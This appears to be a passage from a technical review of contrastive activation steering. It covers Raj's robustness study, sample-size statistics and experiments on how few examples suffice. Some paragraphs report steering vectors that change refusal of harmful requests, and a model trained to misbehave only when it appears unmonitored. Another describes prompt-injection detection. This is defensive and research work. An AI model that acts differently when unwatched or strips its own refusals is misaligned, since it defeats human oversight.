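Raj's study is the most thorough test of whether a chosen setting holds up. It uses mean-difference vectors from paired examples, as in contrastive activation addition, for seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The procedure was:

1. Compute a vector for each behaviour at every layer from between 204 and 900 pairs.
2. Choose a layer using separate validation questions, looking only at behaviour.
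3. At that layer, try eight non-zero strengths between −2 and 2. Keep those that do not reduce accuracy by more than a set budget on any of three benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (plausible continuations).
4. Of the remaining strengths, choose the one with the largest change in behaviour, or leave the model unsteered if none helps.
5. Freeze the layer and strength, then test them on new questions for both behaviour and capability.

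Raj repeated this for increasing and decreasing each behaviour, with budgets of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. The same settings were often best under more than one budget, which left 109 distinct operating points, each a combination of model, behaviour, layer and non-zero strength.

Across the 109 points, the average probability of the intended answer rose by 0.125 on the validation questions and by 0.124 on the held-out ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of gains was 0.945, so choosing the best settings did little to inflate the results here.

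Capabilities were harder to preserve. The table shows how many of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction of change passed both held-out tests. A combination passed if the lower confidence bound on the behavioural gain was above zero and the lower bound on the accuracy change was within the allowed drop on every benchmark.

| Accuracy budget | Non-zero settings chosen | Passed both tests |
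|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Raj acknowledges that the survival rate at 1 point may be low partly because the test is strict. If steering corrected 3% of 1,500 answers and made another 3% wrong, average accuracy would not change. The setting would still fail, because the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy would be more than one point below zero.

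Capabilities outside the three benchmarks also declined. With the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 10.2 points on average, though the test had only 64 questions and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 conditions. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6%. Protecting a few benchmarks therefore gives limited assurance that other capabilities are preserved.

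The effects also weakened on new kinds of input. Raj computed sycophancy vectors from questions about either politics or language research and tested them on the other subject. The change in sycophancy had the intended sign in 14 of 16 conditions but was statistically clear in only 9. In the 9 conditions with a clear effect on the original subject, a median of 46.5% of that effect carried over to the other subject.

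Free text gave the most sobering results. A judge rated responses to 24 prompts per behaviour from 0 to 4.

| Behaviour | Steered to decrease | Unsteered | Steered to increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy responded as intended in both directions. Steering against hallucination increased it, even though the multiple-choice results had looked good enough to select the vector. Llama 3.1 also sometimes kept writing until it reached the length limit, in 7 of 24 responses when steered against refusal. Raj removed those prompts before judging, so the ratings omit this damage. Nobody compared the judge's ratings with human ones.

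Steering one behaviour can also shift another, so Raj measured every behaviour while steering each of the others. These side effects need to be tested directly, because the cosine between two behaviours' vectors only weakly predicted them. The cosine had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the signed effect, and the rank correlation between their absolute values was only 0.04.

### Null directions

A large enough push in almost any direction changes a model's output. To find out whether the behaviour vector does more than that, Raj compared each of the 109 points with three families of null directions:

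- **Same norm.** Random directions with the same length as the behaviour vector.
- **Shuffled labels.** Vectors from the same pairs, after swapping the positive and negative members of each pair with probability one half, again with the same length.
- **Same off-target disruption.** Random directions scaled until they changed the model's next-token probabilities on 48 unrelated prompts about as much as the behaviour vector did. The measure of change was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, and Raj accepted a match within 10%.

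The average gain was close to zero for all three families of null directions, compared with 0.124 for the behaviour vectors. The behaviour vector's gain exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the null gains at 96% of the points for directions with the same norm, 84% for directions with the same disruption, and 72% for directions from shuffled labels.

The first comparison, with a random direction, is the easiest to pass. In 4,096 dimensions, such a direction has a typical cosine of only 0.016 with any given vector, so it barely overlaps with any direction that represents the behaviour.

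Shuffled labels give a much stricter test, which is sometimes too strict. If every pair has the same difference δ, swapping some pairs changes only the length and perhaps the sign of the average. Rescaling then gives exactly δ or −δ, so about half of the null directions are the behaviour vector itself. Real pairs vary, which makes the problem weaker but does not remove it. If δ has a squared length of 25 and the differences have a total variance of 75 around it, a shuffled vector has a typical cosine of about 0.5 with δ. This may be one reason fewer points passed the test, and it means a failure does not show that the vector is meaningless.

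Each family had only 20 null directions per point, too few to estimate a 97.5th percentile well. A vector no better than the nulls would beat all 20 with probability 1 in 21, or 4.8%. Lowering that probability to 2.5% would take at least 39 null directions. Raj therefore treats the percentages as descriptive.

### A minimum standard for claims of control

A researcher who claims that a direction controls a behaviour should fix the layer and strength first, then measure the following on inputs that played no part in choosing them:

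1. The average change in behaviour, with a confidence interval and the strength as a fraction of the activation's length.
2. The share of inputs that backfire at that strength, including inputs on which the model already behaved as intended.
3. The score at several strengths of both signs, with the unsteered score for comparison.
4. Separate ratings of behaviour and quality in free text, with unfinished or meaningless responses counted as failures.
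5. Performance on at least one capability that the researcher did not use to choose the strength.
6. The same behavioural change for null directions of matched strength, preferably including shuffled labels.

Raj's study comes closest to meeting this standard, but it reports average gains without the share of inputs that backfired.

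## What theory predicts when examples are few

The methods differ greatly in how many numbers they have to estimate. A mean difference has d numbers, while a covariance matrix has about d²/2 distinct entries. Statistical theory predicts the error in each estimate, under simplifying assumptions that real activations only partly satisfy.

### The accuracy of a mean difference

Suppose a researcher draws n pairs at random from a large population of pairs whose true mean difference is δ. In this section, m is the squared length of δ, and T is the total variance of the individual differences, summed over all d coordinates. The estimate is

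δ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢ = δ + e

where e is the sampling error. Averaging n independent vectors divides the variance in every direction by n, so the expected squared length of e is T/n. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves a similar result for fixed positive examples and N random negative ones. The total variance of the vector is then that of a single negative example divided by N.

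The squared cosine between δ̂ and δ is

cos² = (δᵀδ̂)² / (‖δ‖² ‖δ̂‖²)

If the error is spread over many directions, very little of it lies along δ. The numerator is then about m², and ‖δ̂‖² is about m + T/n, which gives

cos² ≈ m / (m + T/n)

The dimension d affects this formula only through T, because each extra direction in which the differences vary adds to T. The table uses m = 1 and T = 20.

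| Pairs n | Cosine with δ | Angle | Typical length of δ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.36 | 69° | 2.77 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 63° | 2.24 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 45° | 1.41 |
| 80 | 0.89 | 27° | 1.12 |
| 250 | 0.96 | 16° | 1.04 |

Reaching a cosine of 0.71 takes T/m pairs, and reaching 0.9 takes a little over four times as many. Braun found that real steering vectors also converge at different rates on different datasets, as expected if T/m varies.

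The formula describes a typical sample. In the second pairing of the running example, m = 25 and T = 10, so the predicted cosine for a single pair is 0.85. The four actual cosines average 0.85 but range from 0.45 to 1.00. The spread is wide because the example has only two dimensions. It would be similarly wide in a large model if one or two directions contained most of the noise.

The raw vector gets shorter as n grows, as the last column of the table shows. Its expected squared length is m + T/n, and only m comes from the behaviour. *Does a Shared Temperature Imply a Shared Angular Scale* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the special case of unit vectors to study image classifiers. If the true mean has length A, the mean of n unit vectors has expected squared length A² + (1 − A²)/n.

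This affects how researchers should set the steering strength when they compare sample sizes. At a multiplier of 1, the raw vector from five pairs pushes activations about as far along δ as the one from 250 pairs, but it also adds a random push twice that long, which can make the small sample look harmful. If researchers first scale both vectors to length one, the five-pair vector moves activations less than half as far along δ as the 250-pair vector, so the small sample can look weak instead.

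Having few examples harms detection less than it harms the estimate of the direction. If the activations have the same variance in every direction, the d-prime of the estimated direction is the best possible d-prime times the cosine between the estimated and true directions. With a best d-prime of 4, five pairs would give 1.8, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.90 if the activations are normally distributed. So a direction that is 63 degrees off can make a usable detector, even though most of its length is noise.

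### Estimating m and T from the sample

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) defines a signal-to-noise ratio for steering data as the squared length of the mean difference divided by the sum of the two classes' total variances. This ratio equals m/T when positive and negative examples are drawn independently. Matched pairs can raise m/T because variation shared by both members cancels out of their difference. If the members' deviations from their class means have a correlation of 0.9 in every direction, T is a tenth of what it would be without matching, and the same accuracy requires a tenth as many pairs.

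The same paper also measures the average cosine between each pair's difference and the mean vector. This can be misleading when n is small, because each difference is part of the mean it is compared with. For m = 1 and T = 20, a single difference typically has a cosine of 0.22 with the true δ. Its cosine with the mean of five differences is about 0.49, but pure noise would give 0.45.

A fairer check is to compute two vectors from separate sets of n pairs. Their errors are independent, so the cosine between them is about m/(m + T/n), which is also the squared cosine between each vector and the true vector δ. If two vectors, each computed from 20 pairs, have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, then each has a cosine of about 0.71 with δ, and the vector from all 40 pairs has a cosine of about 0.82 with δ. Three examples are too few for this test.

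### The threshold for PCA

The accuracy of a mean difference improves smoothly from the first example, while PCA can fail completely until the signal or the sample is large enough.

The standard model for studying this is the spiked covariance model, in which one direction has extra variance and the noise has the same variance in every direction. Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, writes each example as

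x = u·v + σξ

where v is the direction to find, u is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and ξ is normal noise. Let s = ‖v‖²/σ² be the signal variance relative to the noise variance per dimension. When n and d are both large, the leading eigenvector of the sample covariance carries information about v only if

s > √(d/n)

For n = 40 examples and d = 4,096 dimensions, the threshold is 10.1, so if the signal's variance is less than about ten times the noise variance per dimension, the first principal component is essentially a random direction. Researchers call the change at this threshold the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) points out that the threshold approaches zero as d/n does.

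The model covers PCA on paired differences without centring. Each difference is the behaviour's shift plus noise, and randomly swapping the members of pairs gives the shift a random sign without changing the matrix M. The signal variance is then m, and the total noise variance T is dσ². *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives a form of the result that, after rearranging, makes the two methods easy to compare:

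cos² for PCA ≈ [s / (s + d/n)] × [1 − d/(n s²)]

The first factor equals the squared cosine of the mean difference. The second accounts for the accuracy lost by not using the labels, and this factor reaches zero at the threshold. The table gives the cosines for n = 40 and d = 4,096, with variances as multiples of the noise variance per dimension.

| Signal variance s | Mean difference | PCA | Largest sample eigenvalue |
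|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0 | 124 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0 | 124 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 129 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 155 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 204 |

For strong signals, PCA does almost as well as the mean difference and needs no labels. For weak signals, PCA fails to find the direction, while the mean difference still overlaps somewhat with the true direction. The size of the first eigenvalue is a poor guide to whether PCA has found a real signal, as the last column shows. With 40 examples, noise alone produces a first eigenvalue of about 124, although the true variance is 1 in every direction.

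The threshold is sharp only in the limit of infinite n and d. In finite samples, Nadler found that the leading eigenvector can still suddenly become unrelated to the true direction when the largest noise eigenvalue exceeds the signal eigenvalue. Near that point, a slightly different sample could yield a random direction instead of a partly correct one.

### Eigengaps and contrastive subspaces

Contrastive PCA subtracts one covariance matrix from another, so the formula above does not apply directly. A more general tool is the Davis–Kahan theorem, which bounds how far an eigenvector can turn when its matrix contains errors. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that depends only on the gaps between the true eigenvalues:

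sin θ ≤ 2‖Â − A‖ / gap

Here A is the true matrix, Â is its estimate, and ‖Â − A‖ is the largest error in the score of any unit vector. The gap is the distance from the eigenvalue of interest to the nearest other eigenvalue. The bound holds for any symmetric matrix, including a difference of covariances, which can have negative eigenvalues.

In the earlier example, topic had a variance of 10 in both sets, while the behaviour had a variance of 4 in the target and 1 in the background. At r = 1, the true scores are 0 for topic and 3 for the behaviour. The estimated topic score is the difference between two sample variances, each about 10. With normal data and n examples in each set, its standard error is about 20/√n. This is 3.2 when n is 40, so topic could easily outrank the behaviour by chance. The bound guarantees an angle below 30 degrees only when the largest error is under 0.75, which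 takes at least 700 examples in each set.

Methods that contrast variances generally have this weakness. Subtraction removes the nuisance variance on average, but the estimation errors from both sets remain, and they are proportional to the variance subtracted. The bound is a worst case, so the actual angle is often smaller.

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, apply this kind of bound to hidden states. They want to locate the first wrong step in a model's chain of reasoning, and use the leading eigenvectors of

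δδᵀ + (covariance of wrong steps) − r × (covariance of correct steps)

If every score is within ε of its true value and the gap exceeds 2ε, the sine of the angle between the estimated and true subspaces is at most 2ε divided by the gap. Under mild conditions on the tails of the data, ε is of order √(d/n), where n is the size of the smaller class, so a large background set does not make up for a small target set.

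They also show that the total score of the k estimated directions is within 2kε of the best possible, even if there is no gap. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, the method may choose the wrong eigenvector and still score almost as well. That is fine for someone who wants any direction with a strong contrast, but not for someone who wants the eigenvector that represents deception and gets one that represents topic.

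*On the Spectral Structure and Objective Equivalence of Orthogonal Multilabel Fisher Discriminants* (Keith-Norambuena and Bekios-Calfa, 2026) gives a similar rate for discriminant directions when examples can have several labels. Its upper bound is of order √(d log d / n) divided by the gap. A lower bound also grows with d/n, so no other method could do much better in the worst case.

### How a low effective dimension helps

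These results assume that activations vary in all d directions, and they suggest that a few dozen examples are far too few when d = 4,096. Alvarez and Baheri point out that the effective dimension is often much smaller than the width of the model. A common measure of it is q = T/λ, where T is the total variance and λ is the largest variance in any direction. If all the variance is spread evenly over q directions, q replaces d in the PCA threshold. It also replaces d in the usual bounds on the error of an estimated covariance matrix.

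Suppose the noise has a variance of 1 in 160 directions and none in the rest. With 40 examples, the PCA threshold falls from 10.1 to √(160/40) = 2. T also falls from 4,096 to 160, so for a signal variance of 20, the cosine between the mean difference and the true direction rises from 0.40 to 0.91.

However, this improvement comes from removing noise. If the same total variance of 4,096 is instead concentrated in 160 directions, each has a variance of 25.6, and PCA finds the signal only if its variance exceeds 51. The mean difference performs the same on average, because the total variance T has not changed. So a low effective dimension helps PCA only if the remaining directions are not correspondingly noisier. A few very strong nuisance directions, such as topic, make the signal harder for PCA to find.

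### Why the covariance cannot be inverted

Discriminant analysis uses Σ⁻¹, but the sample estimate of Σ has no inverse when the sample is small. Within each class, the deviations from the class mean add up to zero, so n examples in two classes provide at most n − 2 independent deviations. For d-dimensional activations, an invertible estimate therefore requires at least d + 2 examples. With 40 examples and d = 4,096, the sample variance is zero in at least 4,058 perpendicular directions.

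Fisher's criterion divides by this variance. Suppose we have only three examples from the table in the first section: the positives (6, 6) and (2, 4) and the negative (3, 2). Along (−1, 2), both positives project to 6 and the negative projects to 1. The gap is 5 and the sample variance is zero, so d-prime is infinite. On all eight examples, the positives range from 4 to 8 and the negatives from −1 to 3, and d-prime is 3.5. This direction still separates the classes well, but in thousands of dimensions many directions have zero sample variance, and most of them would do much worse on new data.

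Collecting slightly more than d examples is not enough either. If both classes are normal with the same covariance, and n and d are large, estimating the covariance multiplies d-prime by about √(1 − d/n), on top of the loss from estimating the means. This factor is close to zero when n is slightly larger than d, and it is 0.71 with 8,192 examples and d = 4,096.

### Any labelling can be separated

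As noted earlier, some direction will separate a small contrast set under almost any labelling. To find the limit, choose any labels yᵢ = ±1 for n points and look for weights w and an offset b such that

wᵀhᵢ + b = yᵢ for every i

These are n linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. Points are in general position if they do not line up in some special way, such as three on one line. If the points are in general position and n ≤ d + 1, the equations are independent, so they have a solution for any labels. For d = 4,096, this holds for up to 4,097 points.

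*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* uses manifold capacity, a more informative measure than perfect separation. It is 2 divided by the smallest number of dimensions in which random projections of the two classes remain separable with high probability. Forty randomly labelled points in general position are separable about half the time in 19 dimensions. If forty labelled examples of a behaviour remain separable in five dimensions, chance is unlikely to explain the separation, but a confound could.

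### What Bickel and Levina proved

When the sample covariance has no inverse, a simple response is to estimate only the variance of each coordinate and treat all correlations as zero. Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, compared this independence rule with Fisher's discriminant for two normal classes with the same covariance. In Fisher's rule, they replaced the missing inverse with the Moore–Penrose inverse, which inverts the non-zero variances and ignores every direction with zero sample variance.

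Their theorem has two parts:

- If d/n grows without limit, the worst-case error of Fisher's rule approaches 50%, the same as guessing.
- If (log d)/n goes to zero, the worst-case error of the independence rule approaches a limit that depends on how strongly the coordinates are correlated.

The proof of the first part shows that Fisher's rule fails even when the true covariance is the identity matrix and there are no correlations to model. With n examples in d dimensions, the sample covariance is nonzero only on a random subspace of about n dimensions, and the Moore–Penrose inverse discards everything outside it. On average, that subspace contains only n/d of the squared length of the mean difference, or about 1% for 40 examples in 4,096 dimensions.

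In the second part, let c be the smallest allowed d-prime of the best possible detector, and let K₀ be the largest allowed ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Ignoring correlations multiplies d-prime by at worst 2√K₀/(1 + K₀). The same bound limited the angle between δ and Σ⁻¹δ. The table shows the worst-case error for c = 4.

| Eigenvalue ratio K₀ | Worst-case error of the independence rule |
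|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 12.5% |
| 30 | 24.0% |
| 100 | 34.6% |

Bickel and Levina roughly estimated K₀ at 30 for a dataset of gene activity in leukaemia, where the independence rule did much better than Fisher's. They expect the typical loss to be smaller than the worst case. But ignoring correlations can fail badly. If every two coordinates have the same positive correlation, K₀ grows with d and the worst-case error approaches 50%. With a correlation of 0.1 and d = 4,096, K₀ is about 456.

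Correlations can matter even with unlimited data. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) compares a rule that uses the correlations with one that ignores them, when the means and covariance are known exactly. In one example, ignoring the correlations raises the error rate from 6.7% to 30.9%.

Two of the assumptions fit activations poorly. One is Bickel and Levina's assumption that the class means become negligible in later coordinates, which allows accurate estimates of the means even when d is much larger than n. The residual stream has no such ordering. Without this assumption, small errors in the means add up across thousands of coordinates, and the independence rule's accuracy can also fall to chance. The cosine formula describes the same problem when T/n is much larger than m.

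The independence rule also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the activation space changes which correlations the rule ignores, and so changes its direction relative to the data. The difference of means and the full discriminant rotate with the data. Since the residual stream has no preferred axes in principle, the theorem is better evidence for simple covariance estimates in general than for the diagonal one.

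### Between the two methods

There are several ways to use part of the covariance. Each replaces Σ in Σ⁻¹δ with a matrix that is easier to invert.

Ridge regression adds a variance k in every direction, and the lemma from Pham and colleagues implies that this limits the angle between the discriminant and the estimated mean difference. If k equals the largest sample variance, the condition number is at most 2 and the angle is at most about 20 degrees. If k is a ninth of that variance, the angle can be up to 55 degrees.

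**Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.** This method takes a weighted average of the sample covariance and a sphere with the same average variance τ:

(1 − ρ)Σ̂ + ρτI

The resulting direction is the same as the ridge solution with k = ρτ/(1 − ρ). What Ledoit and Wolf add is a rule for choosing ρ from the data, without labels for validation. The ideal weight is

ρ = noise / (noise + structure)

The noise is the expected squared error of the sample covariance, and the structure is the squared distance between the true covariance and the sphere. When examples are few, the noise is much larger than the structure, so ρ is close to 1 and the direction is close to the mean difference. As the sample grows, ρ falls towards 0. The rule minimises the error of the covariance matrix, so the ρ it gives may not be the best for detection or steering.

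With 40 examples, the sample varies in at most 38 directions, and shrinkage reduces the mean difference's components along those. The sample variance is zero in all other directions, so the components there keep their relative sizes. Shrinkage is therefore most useful when a few strong nuisance directions account for most of the variance, because they show up even in a small sample. PCA struggles in this same situation.

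An example in scikit-learn's documentation, *Normal, Ledoit-Wolf and OAS Linear Discriminant Analysis for classification*, shows the benefit of shrinkage with 20 training examples and up to 73 features. Only one feature is informative, and the others are independent noise with equal variance. This is the ideal case for shrinkage because the true within-class covariance is itself spherical. Real activations are correlated, so the benefit could be smaller.

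**Diagonal covariance.** This is the independence rule. In the running example, it divides the mean difference (3, 4) by the variances 2 and 1, which gives the direction (3, 8). Its d-prime is 3.6, between 3.3 for the mean difference and 4.1 for the full discriminant.

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, combine a diagonal covariance with shrinkage to detect instructions that an attacker has hidden in the emails or web pages a model reads. They measure how much of each attention head's attention goes to the user's instruction and how much goes to the outside data. Detection was significantly worse with the full covariance, or with a version that included correlations only within layers, even on data like the training data. On other datasets, detection with either alternative fell to chance.

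That result agrees with the theory. One of the models, Llama 3 8B, has 1,024 attention heads, but one training set contains only 546 prompts. The diagonal assumption is also more natural here than in the residual stream, because each coordinate belongs to a particular head.

### What each method must estimate

| Method | Must estimate | How the error behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | d numbers | Squared cosine of m/(m + T/n), with no threshold |
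| PCA on paired differences | The leading eigenvector of one matrix | No information below s = √(d/n), then close to the mean difference for strong signals |
| Contrastive PCA | The leading eigenvector of a difference of two covariances | At most of order √(d/n) divided by the eigengap, with n the size of the smaller set |
| Full discriminant analysis | The mean difference and about d²/2 covariances | No inverse below d + 2 examples, and an extra factor of √(1 − d/n) in d-prime above that |
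| Diagonal covariance | The mean difference and d variances | Small error in the variances if (log d)/n is small, but a permanent loss from ignoring correlations |
| Ridge or Ledoit–Wolf | The mean difference, a covariance and one weight | Close to the mean difference when n is small, and able to use more of the covariance as n grows |

Every method that uses the labels has to estimate the mean difference, so none avoids the error T/n. A better covariance estimate can reduce the influence of noisy directions, but only if they can be identified from the sample. With a handful of examples, the theory therefore favours the difference of means or a discriminant with strong shrinkage, unless a covariance estimated from ordinary transcripts also fits the behaviour.

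The errors in the table measure the distance from each method's own target, which for the difference of means still includes any confounds.

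## How many examples were enough in experiments

Published answers range from one example to about 150, partly because researchers have used different criteria for "enough". Some check whether the steering vector stops changing as they add examples. Others check whether steering works on inputs similar to those in the contrast set, or whether it also works on inputs of a different kind. A vector can meet any one of these criteria without meeting them all.

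### When the vector stops changing

Braun measured stability directly, using mean-difference vectors from layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. The data came from the 36 multiple-choice datasets mentioned earlier, each about a different behaviour. For each behaviour, the procedure was:

1. Compute a reference vector from 500 pairs.
2. Draw a random subset of between 15 and 150 of these pairs, and compute a vector from it.
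3. Measure the cosine between the two vectors.
4. Repeat this for 25 random subsets of each size, and average the cosines.

With 100 pairs, the average cosine exceeded 0.9 for most behaviours, and with 150 it exceeded 0.95. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most behaviours. The true cosines may be slightly lower, because each subset shares its pairs with the reference.

Small subsets did much worse for some behaviours than for others. In the thesis's appendix, the cosines average 0.89 for the six most steerable behaviours and 0.50 for the six least steerable. For one behaviour the mean was 0.19 and the standard deviation was 0.65, so some subsets must have given vectors with a negative cosine. Noise spread evenly over thousands of directions would shrink the cosine but would rarely make it negative, so a few strong directions probably dominate the differences for that behaviour.

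The answer letter may be one of them. If ten pairs are chosen at random, there is about a one in three chance that one letter will be the positive answer in at least seven of them. A split of seven to three leaves 40% of the full difference between A and B in the vector. Anyone with only ten pairs should therefore balance the letters by hand.

For more steerable behaviours, the estimated direction converges with fewer pairs because the pairs' activation differences are more closely aligned. A few pairs are enough when the differences all point in roughly the same direction. Differences that point in many directions largely cancel, and the short vector that remains is hard to estimate. Steering is then also unreliable, because no single shift suits most inputs.

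In Braun's measurements, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable, because parts of them cancel out when averaged. With these ratios, the formula in the previous section predicts cosines of about 0.99 and 0.93 for 100 pairs, which fits the experiment, but only 0.71 and 0.41 for three pairs.

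A direction can converge quickly and still steer poorly. In the same appendix, one of the six least steerable behaviours had an average cosine of 0.90, as high as for the most steerable ones.

Besides the usual pairs that end in an answer, Braun also tried pairs in which one prompt had an instruction encouraging the behaviour and the other had an instruction discouraging it, and recorded the activation just before the answer. Ten such pairs gave a cosine above 0.95 for most behaviours. This is probably because every pair used the same two instructions, which made much of the difference between the prompts identical across pairs.

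With 250 pairs, all seven prompt formats that Braun tested produced steering vectors with similar average effects. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of inputs, depending on the format. Yet vectors for the same behaviour from different formats had cosine similarities as low as 0.07. A researcher can therefore get a stable vector from ten pairs in one format and a different stable vector from ten pairs in another.

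Small samples also make it hard to compare formats. Braun and colleagues report that with 5 to 30 examples, vectors from a single format varied so much that the variation hid any differences between formats. With 200 to 500 examples, repeated samples gave nearly identical vectors, with cosine similarities above 0.99.

### When steering stops improving

A vector can change behaviour without being fully stable. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) measures how the number of examples affects the model's answers. The experiments used mean-difference vectors to steer the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 Instruct. The targets included the Big Five personality traits, political bias, honesty, willingness to accept correction, self-awareness and power-seeking.

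The first test used between 20% (160 examples) and 100% of the training questions, and the results were almost identical throughout. The next test used much smaller sets, with sizes following the Fibonacci sequence (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). The curves flattened at around 80 to 100 examples.

That figure is an average over behaviours that responded very differently. The largest change in the share of matching answers had a standard deviation of about ten percentage points across behaviours, so 80 examples may be more than enough for some and too few for others. *VSPO* (2026), a later paper that uses steering vectors during reinforcement learning, found a similar range for a single behaviour, expertise, whose score rose quickly over the first 100 to 150 pairs and then levelled off.

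A flat curve shows when extra examples stop helping, but not the smallest number that has a useful effect, which matters more to a developer with three verified cases of misconduct. Hao and colleagues give exact figures for the side effects of steering with directions found from few examples. They steered with a strength of 2 and measured the percentage change in the model's score on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge.

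| Examples | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7% | −60.0% |
| 2 | −8.9% | −31.6% |
| 3 | −4.8% | −17.3% |
| 5 | +3.2% | −9.0% |
| 8 | +3.3% | −12.4% |
| 21 | +2.1% | −13.8% |
| 55 | +3.2% | −7.4% |
| 89 | +3.7% | −8.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the first five examples. Vectors made from one to three examples did the most damage, and the 70B model was damaged more than the 8B model at every sample size. This seems to conflict with the paper's other finding, based on coherence ratings of free text, that steering damages larger models less.

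Part of the damage probably comes from the vectors' length. Hao and colleagues add the raw mean difference, which is longer when it comes from fewer examples. In Braun's data, a single pair's difference was from two to more than four times as long as the average, so a multiplier of 2 would push activations much further with one example than with 89. The table therefore doesn't show how much damage a vector from one example would do if it were the same length as a vector from 89.

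Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that the best steering strength depends on the sample size. They studied 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, deception, writing styles and imitations of public figures. For each behaviour, they combined five positive and five negative prompts with 20 questions to make a full contrast set of 200 examples. They built vectors from different numbers of examples and tested strengths from 1 to 10.

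Vectors from small sets of examples worked best at low strengths. With larger sets, the behaviour kept increasing at higher strengths, and text quality collapsed at a higher strength than with small sets. The paper illustrates this with one persona, a vegan, so it is unclear how much the pattern varies among the other 49 behaviours.

Bas and Novak also found that the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank as they added examples, even though steering improved. Sampling error lengthens vectors from small samples (see the previous section), which accounts for the shrinkage and part of the tolerance for higher strengths. But the better steering suggests that the direction itself improved.

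They conclude that researchers should collect more examples instead of looking for pairs that differ as much as possible. The shrinkage supports only the advice to collect more examples. It shows what happens when noise averages out, but provides little evidence about whether pairs that differ more would give a better vector from the same number of examples.

### Optimising a vector on one example

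With a single example, averaging cannot remove any noise. Dunefsky and Cohan proposed an alternative in 2025, which is to search for a vector that changes the model's output on that example. Let x be the prompt, y a chosen output and v the vector added at one layer. To promote the output, one adjusts v by gradient steps to increase

log p(y | x, v)

where p is the probability that the steered model assigns to y. To suppress the output, one decreases the same quantity. The model's weights stay fixed.

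Optimising a vector with gradients takes more information from an example than a mean difference does. The gradient gives the effect on the output of a small change in each of the activation's d coordinates, so, unlike a mean difference, it reflects how the later layers respond. The method also needs no matching negative example, so a developer with one verified case of misconduct could optimise a vector to make that response less likely.

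In some experiments, a single prompt was enough to find a vector that generalised. Vectors from one prompt changed whether models refused many other harmful requests. In a model that researchers had trained to misbehave only when it appeared to be unmonitored, a vector from one harmless prompt could both induce and suppress the harmful choices on other prompts. Overfitting is still a risk with so few examples, because a vector has thousands of free entries, and many different vectors could produce the chosen output on one prompt without affecting the behaviour elsewhere.

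The success rate did not generalise. Some training prompts gave far better vectors than others, even under the same settings, and finding a good one required tests on further prompts. The optimisation can also change the wording of a response without changing the underlying behaviour. When a model had started an answer with a false statement, steering stopped it from writing that it was correcting itself, but the model still switched to the true facts.

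One example can therefore be enough to find an effective vector, but confirming that it works takes more test cases. The method is more useful when a developer can produce those cases than when the misconduct is rare and its triggers are unknown.

### Simulating a training step

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *COLD-Steer*, use a few dozen examples in another way. They ask how the activations would change if the model took one training step on those examples, and add that change without actually training the model. Let θ be the model's weights and g the sum of the gradients of a loss over N examples. The loss is low when the model prefers the desired responses. For a new prompt x, the shift is

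Δh(x) = −(η/N) × [h(x; θ + εg) − h(x; θ)] / ε

where h(x; θ) is the activation with weights θ, η sets the strength and ε is tiny (10⁻⁶). In practice, one runs the prompt through the original model and through a copy with very slightly altered weights, subtracts the activations and scales up the result. The minus sign is there because the gradient points towards a higher loss.

The shift depends on the prompt, so this method does not produce a single behavioural direction. Sharma and Trivedi also test a simpler version that does, which averages the gradients of the loss with respect to the activations and adds the result to the activations for every prompt. They show that the difference of means is a special case of this version, with a loss that falls as the distance between the positive and negative activations grows.

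They compared the methods on seven behaviours, using 50 random pairs for each. The table gives the share of questions on which the model preferred the desired answer, averaged over the behaviours.

| Method | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Difference of means | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained by gradient descent | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
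| Average activation gradient | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Simulated training step | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.93 |

The simulated step was best on average in all three models, and by a wide margin in Qwen, but it was not best for every behaviour. In Llama 2 7B Chat, it lowered the score for preferring immediate rewards from 0.76 to 0.60, while the difference of means left the score unchanged.

Steering Llama 2 7B Chat with the first principal component of the paired differences gave an average of 0.62, no better than leaving the model unsteered. PCA may have failed to find the behaviour from 50 pairs, or the steering may have been too weak, since the researchers tried multipliers of at most 2 and a principal component usually has length one.

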